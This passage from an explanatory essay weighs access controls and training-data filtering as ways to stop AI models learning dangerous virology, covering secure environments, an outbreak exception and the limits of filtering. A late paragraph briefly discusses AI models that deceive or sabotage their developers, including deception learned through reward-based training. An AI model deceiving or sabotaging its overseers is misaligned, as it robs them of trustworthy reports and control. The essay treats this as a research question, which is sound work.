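In a secure environment, researchers send their programs to the data instead of downloading it, and staff check the results before releasing them. Health researchers already work this way with patient records, for example through OpenSAFELY in England. For the most hazardous data, a researcher could train a model inside the environment but not take the model's parameters out.

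The rules would cover only newly created data, since data already online can't be withdrawn. An independent board would write the rules, which would apply to private companies as well as to scientists with government grants. Researchers would classify their own data before collecting it, and a committee would review their classifications by a guaranteed deadline. Researchers could appeal the committee's decision. Deadlines and appeals matter because access schemes can stall, as the EU's scheme for platform data did.

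The proposal isn't law. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, May 2026) suggested a more limited step, a single tiered system for the US government's own biological data.

### Whether anyone can pick out the dangerous data

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, doubt in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) that a narrow restriction is possible. It is hard to tell which features of the training data lead a neural network to a particular prediction, so they think it isn't feasible to identify in advance the data points that would teach a model about virulence but not about, for example, the safety of a harmless virus used to deliver a vaccine. The main alternative would be to leave out large amounts of data, which would probably hinder research. The Academies recommend making more high-quality biological data public.

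The experiments with ESM3, Evo 2 and the twin models answer part of this objection by showing that developers can remove viral data as a whole and leave the rest of a model's abilities nearly intact. But the experiments haven't separated harmful knowledge of viruses from helpful knowledge of the same viruses, which was the Academies' example. Vaccine researchers who need predictions about viruses therefore lose them too.

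The proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues handles that problem better than filtering does, because it controls who gets the data instead of removing it from every model. A vaccine researcher could apply for access and train a model on all of it. "Legitimate researchers should have access," Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*. Pannu also argued that developers who leave out viral data today have to guess which data matters, without expert guidance.

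The levels are still partly guesswork, and Bloomfield and colleagues call them hypotheses to test. They assume that a model needs measurements of how viruses behave to make the most worrying predictions, but acknowledge that several models already predict how well a virus will do from its sequence alone. If larger models can infer dangerous traits from ordinary sequences, controlling only the measurements will achieve much less, and the rules would have to cover far more data. Maiwald and colleagues found little sign of models generalizing from one group of viruses to another, which supports the proposal. But that result comes from one type of model of modest size, and two of the researchers behind it also co-wrote the companion paper.

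### What would have happened in January 2020

Controls on data could also slow the response to a new disease. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), an essay from the University of Virginia, applies the proposal to the start of the pandemic. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus openly on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus enters human cells. Companies were using the results to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that laboratory work might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4.

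The proposal includes an exception for this problem, which would lift the restrictions on a pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak. The essay otherwise praises the proposal, but argues that the exception would be hardest to use early in an outbreak, when it would matter most. In January 2020 nobody knew how far the virus would spread, and a panel of experts might not have met yet. The essay recommends an exception that takes effect without long deliberation.

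One possible solution is to open the data automatically whenever health authorities report an outbreak of a new disease, and let the board close it again later. That would protect the early response, but any data released about a dangerous virus could not be taken back. Once a virus is already infecting people, releasing too much data still seems better than releasing too little, because vaccines and tests then bring immediate benefits. Even a few weeks' delay in a pandemic could cause many deaths, so the proposal isn't ready to become law until it specifies how access would work during an outbreak.

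### Why a narrow limit can favour safety

Opt-outs and filters can remove similar amounts of text with very different results. The opt-outs in Fan and colleagues' experiment barely reduced their small models' performance, because other sites covered the same subjects. The keyword search in *Deep Ignorance* removed a similar share of its corpus, but from one subject, wherever it appeared. The models lost knowledge of that subject and little else. Restricting a topic can therefore remove a particular danger, while restricting text by owner mostly removes things a model can learn elsewhere.

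Developers also have fewer ways around a limit on new laboratory data. They can have a model rewrite a newspaper article, but it can't reliably predict the result of an experiment nobody has done. Producing such data takes equipment, money and expertise, and the laboratory can decide who sees it first.

These limits should slow safety research only slightly. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of safety research needs the controlled data and takes 50% longer because of the controls. Safety research overall then takes 0.5% longer. The delay to general capabilities would also be close to zero, so the restriction looks slightly harmful when judged by relative slowdown. That measure leaves out the restriction's benefit, which is to make a catastrophe less likely.

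Limits on dangerous biological data might even help some safety researchers. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that developers have less reason to worry about releasing a model's parameters if attackers can't get the data they need to retrain it. Releasing the parameters would help outside researchers, who often depend on open-weight models.

The burden would fall mainly on biologists, especially those in small laboratories. A secure environment with enough chips to train models is expensive, and Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared one. Without that money, large institutions would have an advantage, much as rich companies do under copyright licensing.

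### Dangers that a data limit can't remove

Controls on new data don't affect sequences and papers that are already public, or models that people have already downloaded. They also don't apply abroad unless other countries adopt them. Bloomfield and colleagues say the system can work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories joins.

Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues noticed that removing toxic text from training data had sometimes made models easier to provoke into bad behaviour. They hypothesise that filtering suits scientific knowledge better because such knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, while a model can be rude or go along with a harmful request without any specific knowledge.

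Deception probably counts as behaviour. A model could learn to deceive from novels, history or everyday conversation, and reward-based training might teach it to mislead people even if it had read none of them. Chen and colleagues suggest removing research papers that describe how an AI might deceive or sabotage its developers. This could make a model less skilled at deception and sabotage, but in Tice and colleagues' experiment the benefit of removing text about AI shrank after post-training. A model meant to help with safety research would also need to know what the removed papers say.

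Computer hacking is also hard to isolate because finding a flaw in a program takes many of the same skills as fixing it, and models can learn both from code that is public and often openly licensed. Anthropic warns that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them.
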